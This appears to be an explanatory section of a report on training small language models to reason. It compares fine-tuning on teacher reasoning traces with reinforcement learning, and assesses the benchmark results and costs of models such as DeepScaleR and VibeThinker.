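In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) examined which words changed most in a student's predictions after training on long traces. They were mostly words such as "wait", "But" and "Let", which the researchers class as speaking style. Students in the False Promise study also copied their teacher's manner, but in a reasoning trace these words serve a purpose. "Wait" usually comes before a check, and inserting it raised s1's AIME score by two problems. So a student can improve by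 picking up a habit of expression, provided that it has the mathematics to carry out the check.

### When the traces are too long for the student

Very small students often lack that mathematics. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama chat models on solutions to the same 7,500 problems from the MATH training set. One version of the data had long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, and the other had short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They averaged each student's scores on five mathematics tests, from grade-school problems to olympiads.

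| Qwen student | Long traces | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Students of 3 billion parameters or fewer learned more from short solutions, while larger ones learned more from long traces. The Llama students showed the same split. In one example, a small student trained on long traces repeated the same thoughts and never stopped, which resembles what DeepSeek saw when it tried RL on small models. The 0.5B and 1B students also did slightly better with a 3B teacher than with a 72B one.

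Li and colleagues' finding that small models learn less well from long traces seems to conflict with DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which learned from long traces and beat GPT-4o at mathematics. The starting model may explain the difference. The disadvantage of long traces was much smaller for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, and Li and colleagues suspect that small models struggle because they know too little of the subject. DeepSeek built its student on the same family of mathematics models. It also used more than 80 times as many reasoning examples as Li and colleagues, and neither team tested whether quantity alone can overcome the problem.

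Their remedy, which they call mix distillation, combines one long trace with every four short solutions. They tried it on two 3B students.

| Training data | Qwen 3B, average | Llama 3B, average |
|---|---|---|
| Long traces | 40.3 | 32.5 |
| Short solutions | 43.4 | 33.1 |
| One long to four short | 45.9 | 35.1 |

The Qwen student's answers averaged 3,385 tokens when it was trained on long traces, 576 when trained on short solutions and 1,249 when trained on the mixture. The mixed student still tried alternative approaches, but it was better at stopping. Mixing solutions from a strong and a weak teacher in the same proportion worked about as well.

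The mixture gains only 2 to 2.5 points over short solutions alone, and some of the tests are very small. On AIME, the Qwen student solved three of 30 problems with either method. The finding that students below a certain size can't make good use of long traces is better supported than the remedy, because it appeared in two model families and across several sizes. For the small models with the most surprising scores, this finding means that the choice of starting model and the length of the traces matter as much as the strength of the teacher.

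### What the recipes of 2026 have added

By 2026 developers had largely accepted that SFT on curated traces works. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) cites s1's dataset, Sky-T1, Bespoke-Stratos (the data behind Bespoke-32B) and OpenThoughts as evidence that this method produces competitive models of up to about 32 billion parameters, but notes that RL often does better. Much of the newer work tries to make the data cheaper or apply the method to longer tasks.

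Generating thousands of long traces with a strong teacher and then discarding most of them is expensive. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) proposes a way to predict how useful a trace will be without generating all of it. It builds on an earlier finding that a student's loss on the first 100 to 1,000 tokens of a trace, tracked during fine-tuning, is a good indicator of the whole trace's quality. Measuring that loss required fine-tuning on a complete set of traces, so it saved little. The new method aims to remove that requirement.

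Other developers have found uses for failed attempts. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which 90% of the training examples give the student a problem and a wrong solution. The student learns to write a reflection on the error, then a correct solution. The wrong solution is part of the input, so the student doesn't learn to reproduce it. In the other 10%, the student sees only the problem and learns the corrected solution. This is more controlled than s1's approach, which trained the student to imitate both wrong and right traces.

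A developer can also use traces from its own model. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful solutions from early RL runs to the curated traces used for the next round of SFT.

The largest change is in the length and type of task. *RepoEviAgent* (2026) applies the recipe to agents, which are models that work through a task over many turns. Its agents answer questions about entire code repositories. GLM-5.3, a strong coding model, attempts each question four times, with up to 250 turns per attempt. The answers can't be checked against a single number, so Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 compares each attempt with a list of requirements, and the developers keep only attempts that meet every essential one. The training examples are up to 256,000 tokens long, eight times the limit DeepSeek set for R1's students. For students that can read only 128,000 tokens at once,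 the developers split and summarise the longer examples.

Using a model as the checker extends distillation to tasks that no simple program can grade. It also weakens the safeguard that separated DeepSeek's data from the imitation datasets of 2023, because any mistake the checker misses goes into the training data as a correct example.

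## What does training on traces change that reinforcement learning does not?

DeepSeek's 32B base model gained much more from SFT on a teacher's traces than from RL alone, partly because the two methods have different objectives.

### The two objectives

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the student writes the whole solution y when it sees problem x. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The two objectives are then short:

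- SFT minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over solutions y that the teacher wrote.
- RL maximises the average of r(x, y) over solutions y that the student writes, where r is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

The SFT loss is lowest when the student writes each kind of solution as often as the teacher does. Suppose that, on the problem about the sum of square roots, the teacher uses calculus in 60% of its solutions, geometry in 30% and trial and error in 10%. If the student chooses geometry only 0.1% of the time, that choice adds 6.9 to its loss on each geometric solution in the data, compared with 1.2 if it chooses geometry 30% of the time. SFT therefore trains the student to use all of the teacher's methods, including those it is too weak to carry out. This may be partly why Li and colleagues' smallest students did worse on long traces.

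RL tends to narrow the range of responses a model produces. Suppose a student starts with the same mixture of methods and gets the right answer in 90% of its attempts by calculus, 50% by geometry and 20% by trial and error. Its average reward is 0.71, but using calculus every time would raise this to 0.90, so the best policy under the RL objective drops the other two methods. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of narrowing in a 4B Qwen model. Across 16 answers to the same competition problem, the base model opened in 15.6 different ways on average. The RL-trained version opened in 3.2, usually with some form of "Alright, I have this problem".

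### One attempt and many attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 5% chance per attempt, pass@64 is about 96%. A group of 16 attempts, the size DeepSeek used, contains a correct one 56% of the time. When it does, RL can reinforce that attempt, which makes later successes more likely.

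If a student has a 0.01% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@64 is 0.6%, and about one in 600 groups of 16 attempts contains a correct one. RL gets almost no signal from such a problem. SFT gets its largest signal there, because its loss, −log p, is greatest for the tokens to which the student gave the lowest probability. A teacher's trace can therefore teach the student a step it would almost never have taken.

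Pass@1 and pass@k, averaged over a whole test, can rank two models differently. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, give an example with three questions. One model solves the first two questions in 90% of attempts and the third in 0.3%. Another solves each question in 50% of attempts. The first model has the higher pass@1 (60% versus 50%) but the lower pass@256 (85% versus 100%). Researchers therefore read pass@1 as a measure of reliability, and pass@k at a large k as a measure of which problems a model can solve at all.

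Lucky guesses complicate the second reading. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a pass@256 of about 23%. A good score at large k is convincing only if some of the successful attempts also contain sound reasoning.

### Does RL find new solutions?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The RL models came from several research groups and covered mathematics, code and problems with images. They led at k = 1, in some cases by nearly 30 points, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. During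 one RL run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell.

Guessing doesn't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful attempts at the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found a correct derivation for 24 of the 25 problems. They saw the same pattern in code, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

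They concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, and that the base model sets an upper limit. But they left open whether much more RL would change this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for RL that follows a curriculum.

Kim and colleagues looked for the cause by sorting problems by how many of a 1.5B base model's 256 attempts were right.

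| Correct attempts by the base model, out of 256 | Gain in success rate after RL (training problems) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 points |
| 1–4 | 0.6 points |
| 17–64 | 24.7 points |
| 65–128 | 36.6 points |

RL sometimes made the model worse at problems that the base model rarely solved. On the test set, the RL model never solved 16.7% of the problems that the base model had solved one to four times. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how RL samples attempts. With eight attempts per problem, the chance of at least one correct attempt is only 3% to 12% for a problem in the "1–4" group, but at least 90% for one in the "65–128" group. Nearly all updates therefore come from the easier problems, and they can lower the probability of the rare correct solution to a hard one.

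This could suggest that RL only selects from answers the base model can already produce. To test this, Kim and colleagues ran SFT on up to eight of the base model's own correct solutions to each training problem.

| Training of the 1.5B model | Accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 62.6 |
| SFT on the base model's correct solutions | 63.4 |
| RL | 74.8 |
| SFT on the RL model's correct solutions | 74.2 |

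Imitating the base model's correct solutions produced almost no improvement, while imitating the RL model's produced as much as RL itself. The two sets of solutions must differ in some way that matters, but the RL model's were not longer and contained fewer words such as "wait". Kim and colleagues conclude that RL produced solutions of a quality outside the base model's range. The experiment also shows that SFT can transfer what a model learns through RL. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a similar result for an idealised model. SFT on only flawless example solutions leaves the model inefficient, and SFT on the traces of an RL-trained model helps to correct this.

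Yue and colleagues had reached a different conclusion. They measured the probability that the base model assigns to the RL model's solutions and found that it was about as high as for the base model's own more typical answers. But they checked only two AIME problems, and their measure averages over all the tokens in an answer, so it can miss a few decisive ones.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that such tokens exist. They had the 4B base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems while its RL-trained version ran alongside it. When the two models' most probable next tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, they used the RL model's token. Otherwise they sampled from the base model.

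| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 61.6 |
| RL model | 19.8 | 61.4 |
| Base model with about 4% of tokens from the RL model | 19.0 | 67.5 |

In the main run, with 16 attempts per problem, the inserted tokens recovered 90.5% of the RL model's gain in pass@1. In one successful solution, the base model had added 404 and 405 to get 809 and was about to move on. The program inserted "Wait", and the text continued with a check for double counting.

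A few tokens can change the rest of a solution, and the combined solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Starting each solution with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, after a formula and before a new heading, cut pass@1 from 10.0 to 4.5. Forcing "Wait" had helped s1, but s1 had already been trained on traces in which a check usually follows that word. The RL model seems to choose a word that fits at a given point, which a fixed rule doesn't reproduce.

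The first two rows of the table are consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings, since the RL model nearly doubled pass@1 but had no advantage at 256 attempts. The third row makes it harder to say that RL adds nothing new, because the combination solved more problems than the RL model and probably more than the base model, though its lead over the base model could be chance. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the combination reaches solutions the base model could never write, since 256 attempts can't show what it would write in a million. Running both models at every step also takes more compute than running either one alone.

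### What a teacher's traces add

Yue and colleagues found that distillation behaved differently from RL. DeepSeek's 7B student had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested, and the gap didn't close as k increased. But the student had trained on 800,000 examples, so the gain could have come from R1's way of reasoning or from mathematics that the base model had never learned.

Kim and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with the 1.5B model. They kept only the training problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, then wrote solutions to those problems. The researchers reasoned that a student trained on these solutions would learn the teacher's patterns of reasoning without learning new mathematics. The student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but at large k its advantage over the base model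 disappeared.

DeepSeek's 1.5B student kept its advantage, with a pass@256 of 70.0% on AIME 2025 compared with 56.7% for the base model. Doubling the base model's attempts to 512 didn't raise its score, which is some evidence that random guesses weren't inflating it. The two students differed most on hard problems. Of 18 that the base model had solved one to four times, the student trained only on patterns never solved seven, and DeepSeek's student never solved two.

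Kim and colleagues first concluded that distillation widens the range of solvable problems only when it brings in new knowledge. In *RLVR vs. Distillation*, the NeurIPS version, they call this a conjecture, which fits the evidence better. DeepSeek's student had a different teacher, far more data and harder problems, and any of these might explain its advantage. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts also may not know everything in a good solution to it, so QwQ's solutions may have taught some mathematics.

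*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used far fewer examples. They had R1 write one solution to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model with SFT on all 920 solutions, including the 14.6% that were wrong. They compared the student with three models that other groups had trained from the same base model by RL alone.

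| Training | Problems used | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@8 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 8.3 | 27.9 | 34.9 |
| RL (SimpleRL) | 8,000 | 10.2 | 28.1 | 48.4 |
| RL (DAPO) | 17,000 | 32.9 | 51.7 | 48.7 |
| RL (ORZ) | 57,000 | 33.3 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| SFT on R1's solutions | 920 | 50.0 | 74.7 | 60.0 |

SFT took under three hours on fewer than 16 processors, whereas the RL runs typically took more than 48 hours on more than 64. These figures exclude the compute used to train R1. The 920 problems came from earlier years of AIME, the competition used as the main test, although some of the RL datasets also included old AIME problems.

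Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to flexible reasoning. Their student often changed approach or questioned its own steps, while the RL models mostly followed a fixed plan, as the base model did. When the researchers blocked words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", the student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 61.2 to 50.3. The student sometimes switched to Chinese to express the same doubts, so it had learned more than the use of particular English words.

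These results don't necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that patterns of reasoning alone don't extend what a model can solve. Hu and colleagues tested at most eight attempts per problem, and two of their three RL models also gained over 20 points in pass@8. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the RL model was still ahead of its base model at 128 attempts and level with it only at 256. Hu and colleagues' results are strong evidence that a few traces can improve reliability faster than RL, but they don't show whether their student could solve problems that the base model never would.

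A student trained on traces copies its teacher's habits, good or bad, while RL reinforces whatever the checker accepts. For example, every answer in DAPO's RL training data was a whole number. On one test problem, the model correctly worked out 3/56 and then tried to convert it to a whole number. Asked a multiple-choice question about a planet's rotation, it picked the right option, C, but gave its final answer as 3.

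### Why copying has a ceiling

The average SFT loss is a fixed amount, which comes from the teacher's own variability, plus a penalty for differences between the student and the teacher. The penalty is zero only when the two match. If the teacher solves a problem in 25% of its attempts, a perfect copy also solves it in 25%, and it makes the same mistakes as often as the teacher does.

Closer imitation can even make a student worse. Suppose a teacher gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 70% and two wrong answers 20% and 10%, while the student already gives them 85%, 10% and 5%. The student can reduce the imitation loss only by lowering the probability of the right answer. *Learning Beyond Full Imitation* (2026) proves a general version of this for classifiers. Once a student gives every wrong option no more probability than its teacher does, it can't move closer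 to the teacher without shrinking the right answer's lead over at least one wrong option.

The first models distilled from R1 still performed worse than R1, so their own limits held them back more than their teacher's did. The teacher's limits matter when a student gets close to matching it, and developers have several ways to raise them.

If the teacher solves a problem in 5% of attempts, 64 attempts will almost always produce at least one correct trace. A developer who trains the student only on the correct traces is in effect using the teacher's pass@64 to improve the student's pass@1. Filtering can't help with problems the teacher never solves, and it works directly only on the training problems, where the developer knows the answers.

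Kim and colleagues' experiment with the base model's own solutions shows how much this second limit can matter. Student and teacher started as the same model, so any gain put the student ahead of its teacher. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points on the training problems but by only 0.8 on new ones. A 3B model gained 3.8 points on new problems. Filtering lifted both students above their teachers, but only slightly.

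A developer who doesn't know the answers can sample many traces per problem and keep those that reach the teacher's most common answer. If the teacher is right 25% of the time and no wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time, the most common answer will usually be right. This kind of voting fails when the teacher consistently makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues report that the 1.5B base model solved 60.6% of MATH-500 problems per attempt, 72.0% by majority vote over 256 attempts, and 97.2% at least once. These figures suggest that voting would give a student better examples than the teacher's average attempt, but much worse ones than a checker that knows the answers would.

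**Using several teachers.** Two teachers that each solve 60% of a set of problems would cover 84% between them if their failures were independent. In practice they cover less, because models tend to find the same problems hard. Different teachers also write differently, and a student can't easily copy all of them at once. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) reports a related problem with a single teacher. SFT on solutions that the teacher had written at every stage of its own RL worked less well than SFT on fresh solutions from the finished teacher. The paper also describes an earlier method, GRAPE, that collects solutions from several sources and keeps the one to which the student assigns the highest probability.

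Students can learn from signals other than imitation. Tiwari and colleagues matched ordinary distillation, on average, by also training the student to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, so it learned from the teacher's failures without copying them. A developer can also follow SFT with RL, as VibeThinker's did, which rewards the student's own successes whether or not the teacher would have produced them. Some newer methods combine imitation and RL in one step. In tests with three students, *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports a higher pass@1 on mathematics from building the teacher's preferences into the RL objective than from either RL alone or matching the teacher's probabilities. Students can also outperform their teachers through on-policy distillation, though in one case, reported in *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026), the student's lead in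 mathematics was small, at 36.2 to 35.3.

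## How do small students come to outscore much larger models?

DeepSeek used only SFT on its small students, but other groups soon added RL. Many started with the smallest student, which has 1.5 billion parameters, because a university could afford to run RL on it.

### More training for R1's smallest student

In February 2025 Luo, Tan and colleagues at Berkeley announced DeepScaleR, a model they made by running RL on R1's 1.5B student with about 40,000 competition problems. These included AIME exams from 1984 to 2023, but not the 2024 exam they used as a test. RL of this kind is slow because the model must generate every attempt in full. Luo and colleagues estimated that copying DeepSeek's set-up, with room for 32,000 tokens per attempt, would take at least 70,000 hours on A100 graphics processors even for a model this small. They limited attempts to 8,000 tokens at first, then raised the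 limit to 16,000 and later 24,000. This cut the total to 3,800 hours, or about $4,500.

DeepScaleR scored 43.1 on AIME 2024, up from the student's 28.8. Luo and colleagues announced that it surpassed o1-preview, which they listed at 40.0. But OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports 44.6 for o1-preview, which would put DeepScaleR 1.5 points behind. On MATH, DeepScaleR scored 87.8, higher than either source's figure for o1-preview (81.4 or 85.5).

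Two other groups later tested DeepScaleR on AIME 2024. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 40.2, and *R3* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 40.4 in one table and 38.5 in another. Some of this spread is chance, since random error alone can easily amount to two points with 16 attempts at each of 30 problems, as in the *R3* tests. Differences in length limits and answer checkers add to the spread. The scores suggest that DeepScaleR roughly matched o1-preview at competition mathematics.

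By then o1-preview was five months old, and OpenAI's announcement of it had listed a score of 74.4 for the full o1. R1 scored 79.8, 37 points more than DeepScaleR, whose starting model had been trained on R1's traces.

Jiang and colleagues' method, R³, got better results from the same student and the same 40,000 problems. When every attempt in a group fails, or every attempt succeeds, ordinary RL gives the model nothing to learn from, so R³ adds stored attempts from earlier in training that had the opposite result. If the model keeps failing a problem, R³ puts one of its old wrong answers in the prompt and asks it to work out what went wrong. R³ also ranks attempts that were cut off before reaching an answer, using the model's uncertainty at each token, so that these also provide some signal.

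R³ scored 47.5 on AIME 2024. Removing any one of its three parts lowered the score. Without the stored attempts, it fell to 35.6, below the 40.4 of DeepScaleR, a simpler method that used the same data, so it is hard to say how much each part contributes.

He and colleagues instead dropped nearly all the special techniques. They kept the same settings throughout and trained for longer, with about 9 million attempts compared with DeepScaleR's 1.8 million. Their model scored 52.6. In Jiang and colleagues' own comparison, this simpler model scores higher than R³ on AIME, at 53.5, although they describe R³ as state of the art. R³'s answers are shorter, averaging about 7,600 tokens on AIME compared with the simpler model's 9,200.

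The table gives each group's own measurements. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B is another distilled model of the same size.

| Starting model | RL method | AIME 2024 before RL | AIME 2024 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's 1.5B student | DeepScaleR | 28.8 | 43.1 |
| R1's 1.5B student | R³ | 28.1 | 47.5 |
| R1's 1.5B student | JustRL | 29.9 | 52.6 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | JustRL | 58.8 | 69.7 |

OpenMath-Nemotron scored higher before any RL than R1's student after the best of these three runs. So what a 1.5B model learned from its teacher seems to have mattered more than the choice of RL recipe. He and colleagues argue that distillation can't take a student past its teacher, while RL can keep improving the student after distillation has stopped helping. RL kept improving their students, but none of the four models reached R1's score of 79.8.

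### Preparing a model for RL

VibeThinker-1.5B did reach it, nine months after DeepScaleR. Xu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, part of the family of mathematics models that DeepSeek had used for its own small students. The base model scored 6.7 on AIME 2024, and the finished model scored 80.3.

Xu and colleagues used the supervised stage, SFT, to prepare the model for RL. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during SFT, and usually start RL from the one with the highest pass@1. Suppose checkpoint A always solves 60% of the training problems and never solves the others, while checkpoint B solves every problem half the time. A has the higher pass@1, 60% to 50%, but RL can learn nothing from A's attempts because all its attempts at any one problem get the same reward. B both succeeds and fails on each problem, so RL can reinforce the successful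 attempts. Xu and colleagues therefore chose checkpoints by pass@k, which favours B.

They did this separately for algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics. A language model wrote a set of test problems for each area, and the checkpoint with the best pass@k on each set became that area's specialist. They then merged the four specialists by averaging their parameters, so a parameter with values of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.15 in the specialists becomes 0.12 in the merged model. Averaging unrelated models would normally produce nonsense, but these four came from the same training process, which probably kept their parameters close together.

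Xu and colleagues write that the merged model did very well on both pass@1 and pass@k, but they publish neither score, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise from 6.7 to 80.3 came from the teachers' traces and how much from RL. OpenMath-Nemotron scored 58.8 before RL, which suggests that the traces could account for most of the rise.

### Weighting RL towards half-solved problems

The RL stage trained on mathematics first and code afterwards. Its main novelty was a weight, w, which multiplies the value of every attempt at a problem. The weight depends on p, the share of attempts at that problem that were correct:

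w = exp(−λD), where D = p ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.5)

D measures how far p is from one half. When the model solves the problem half the time, D is zero and the weight w is 1. The constant λ controls how quickly w falls as p moves away from one half, and λ = 0 gives ordinary RL.

If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, the two terms of D are 0.125 × ln 0.25 = −0.173 and 0.875 × ln 1.75 = 0.490, so D is about 0.316. Seven successes in eight give the same D, since the two terms only swap places. Xu and colleagues don't say what value of λ they used, so the table uses two. The last three columns apply the weight to the value that ordinary RL gives a correct attempt.

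| Correct attempts | w if λ = 1 | w if λ = 5 | Value of a correct attempt, unweighted | Value if λ = 1 | Value if λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.73 | 0.21 | +2.65 | +1.93 | +0.54 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.73 | 0.21 | +0.38 | +0.28 | +0.08 |

Ordinary RL gives a rare success a strong push, which the weight w reduces. One success in eight attempts still counts for more than a success on a problem solved half the time if λ is below about 3, and for less if λ is higher. The weighting shifts training towards problems of middling difficulty. Xu and colleagues say that it encourages correct but improbable solutions, which is an odd description because w never exceeds 1 and so can't strengthen the push on any attempt.

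There is independent evidence that models learn fastest from problems they solve only some of the time. In *DRIVE*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025) at Tencent ran RL on a 32B student using 175 programming-contest problems. They grouped the problems by how often the model solved them at the start. The middle group improved fastest, and the hardest group barely improved.

But Zhu and colleagues took this as a reason to concentrate on the hardest problems, with at least 64 attempts at each. On 33 recent problems from the contest site Codeforces, the student's score fell slightly, from 11.5% to 10.2%, after ordinary RL on about 9,000 training problems. A version whose training ended with the hardest problems reached 18.2%. That is only about two more problems than the student solved before RL, though the method also beat ordinary RL on the other tests they ran.

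The two approaches are easier to reconcile if we consider the number of attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. With few attempts, most of the compute spent on very hard problems is wasted, so giving them less weight loses little. With many attempts, those problems become worth the compute. Xu and colleagues report no run without the weighting, so its contribution to VibeThinker's score is unknown.

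### What the 1.5B model achieved, and at what cost

Xu and colleagues compared VibeThinker-1.5B with the original R1 on several tests. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, another competition for high-school students.

| Test | VibeThinker-1.5B | R1 (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.3 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 50.4 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 | 65.9 |

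The small model's lead on AIME 2024 is about ten more correct answers in 1,920 attempts, which is effectively a tie. Its leads on the two 2025 competitions are probably too large to be due to chance. R1 was 10 points ahead in programming and much further ahead in science, as it was on GPQA. The small model's wins were all in math, the subject that its base model and first stage of RL had focused on.

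Xu and colleagues took competing models' scores from published sources, which aren't always comparable. For example, they list R1's 1.5B student at 15.9 on GPQA, while DeepSeek reports 33.8. Random guessing would get about 25, so the lower figure probably reflects unfinished or badly formatted answers. The comparison with R1 on AIME 2024 is better matched, since both teams averaged 64 attempts per problem.

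The $7,800 training cost covers 3,900 hours on H800 graphics processors at $2 an hour. It excludes the costs of training the base model, which Alibaba paid for, training the teachers, and writing the traces. Most of the traces came from public datasets that other people had paid to produce. DeepSeek put the cost of creating the fine-tuning data for R1 at $10,000, and a similar cost would more than double VibeThinker's total. The figure also excludes experiments before the final run, and researchers usually run many before one works.

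Xu and colleagues compare the $7,800 with $294,000 for R1, a figure that also excludes the cost of the base model. This is a reasonable comparison of what each developer spent on the last stages of training. But R1's developers had to work out how to train a reasoning model by RL, while VibeThinker's could start from published methods and other models' solutions.

### From 1.5 to 3 billion parameters

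VibeThinker-3B followed in June 2026. Xu and colleagues built it on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an Alibaba base model specialised for programming, and described the supervised stage in more detail than before. They started with problems that had trustworthy answers or tests, and made new ones by combining concepts or changing the constraints. The new problems had no answer key, so they had "strong teacher models" attempt each one several times and used the most common answer as the reference answer.

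The teachers also wrote several solutions to each problem, and the developers kept the different correct ones, not just the best. Like choosing checkpoints by pass@k, this gives RL more ways of solving a problem to choose between. The student trained for five epochs on the whole dataset, then two on a harder subset. The developers built this subset from problems that VibeThinker-1.5B got wrong in at least six of eight attempts, and dropped any trace shorter than 5,000 tokens.

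RL then covered mathematics, code and science in turn, with the same weighting as before. DeepScaleR and VibeThinker-1.5B had both saved compute by starting with a low limit on output length. But when Xu and colleagues tried this with the 3B model, it learned to cut its reasoning short and didn't fully recover when they raised the limit. They suspect that the low limit had helped the 1.5B model by removing rambling traces, and that the 3B model had few of these to remove because it had learned from cleaner data. They set its limit at 64,000 tokens from the start instead.

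To shorten the answers afterwards, they adjusted the rewards for correct attempts only. Suppose three correct attempts take 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Their formula changes the rewards from 1 each to 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84, while wrong attempts still get 0. The average reward stays the same, and a short wrong answer never gets a higher reward than a long correct one.

The next step was self-distillation, in which the teachers were earlier versions of the student, all the same size as it. Training on code after mathematics can erode some of what the model learned about mathematics, so the developers went back to the checkpoints saved after each stage of RL. They had each checkpoint generate new solutions in the subject it had just been trained on, kept only the correct ones, and measured the student's average loss per token on each. They then trained a single model on these solutions by SFT,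 preferring those with middle-to-high loss. The student has little to learn from a solution with very low loss because it could already have written it, and a very high loss often means that something is wrong with the text.

Kim and colleagues found that SFT on an RL-trained model's solutions passes on that model's gains, which is a good reason to expect this to work. A final round of RL trained the model to follow formatting instructions.

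The finished model scored 94.3 on AIME 2026 and 80.2 on version 6 of LiveCodeBench. On AIME 2025 it scored 91.4, compared with the 1.5B model's 74.4 seven months earlier. The newer model had twice as many parameters, a different base model, new data and probably stronger teachers, so the 17-point gain can't be attributed to any one change. Xu and colleagues also tested it on programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026 and report a similarly high score.

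### Did any student beat its teacher?

Headlines about a small model beating a large one usually refer to an older large model, although readers often take them to mean that the student has overtaken its teacher. The table compares each claim with the best score available on the same test at the time, among the models for which these developers list scores.

| Claim | Model it beat | Best score available |
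|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, February 2025: 43.1 on AIME 2024 | o1-preview (September 2024): 40.0 or 44.6 | R1 (January 2025): 79.8 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B, November 2025: 74.4 on AIME 2025 | R1 (January 2025): 70.0 | GPT-5 (August 2025): 94.6 |
| VibeThinker-3B, June 2026: 94.3 on AIME 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025): 91.7 | GLM-5 (February 2026): 95.8 |

The 1.5B model was 20 points behind GPT-5, or six problems out of 30. DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1 scored 87.5, also well ahead of the 1.5B model. Xu and colleagues left both larger models out of their comparison that November, though they acknowledged a gap to the best models. The scores for GPT-5 and the updated R1 appear in their report on the 3B model.

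VibeThinker-3B came much closer to the best score, but AIME 2026 could no longer separate the leading models. The large models that Xu and colleagues list as top-tier, from MiniMax M2.7 at 89.8 to GLM-5 at 95.8, all fall within two problems of one another. Top scores are lower on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level problems, where VibeThinker-3B scored 76.4, behind Gemini 3 Pro at 83.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus at 83.8. On LiveCodeBench it was level with DeepSeek V3.2 (80.8) and 7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. The AIME comparison also omits newer models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which Xu and colleagues included in their contest results.

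They also report a higher score of 97.1 on AIME 2026, which would beat every model in the table. For this score, the model attempts each problem 32 times, and it picks out five claims from each attempt and checks them. An attempt's weight is the share of its claims that pass, raised to the fifth power, and the answer with the largest total weight wins. An attempt with no failed claims has a weight of 1, so it outvotes three attempts that agree on a different answer but each have one failed claim, which total 3 × 0.8⁵ = 0.98.

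This may be a good way to use a cheap model, but the other models' scores come from single attempts, so 94.3 is the figure to compare with them. Extra attempts help other models too. OpenAI reports that o1-preview's score on AIME 2024 rose from 44.6 to 56.7 when it answered by majority vote over 64 attempts.

Whether any of these models beat its teacher depends on which model taught it. DeepScaleR's starting model had learned from R1, which was far ahead of DeepScaleR. o1-preview, the model DeepScaleR was said to beat, can't have supplied the reasoning traces, because OpenAI hid them from users.

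R1 may have been one of VibeThinker-1.5B's teachers. Public datasets such as the one behind Bespoke-32B contain R1's traces, but Xu and colleagues don't list the datasets they used. If R1 was the only teacher, the student outscored its teacher on AIME 2025 and HMMT, and filtered traces and RL together could explain this. If the updated R1 was among the teachers, the student scored 13 points below that teacher on AIME 2025. The 3B model's teachers are equally uncertain, except in self-distillation, and Xu and colleagues don't report its scores before and after that step.

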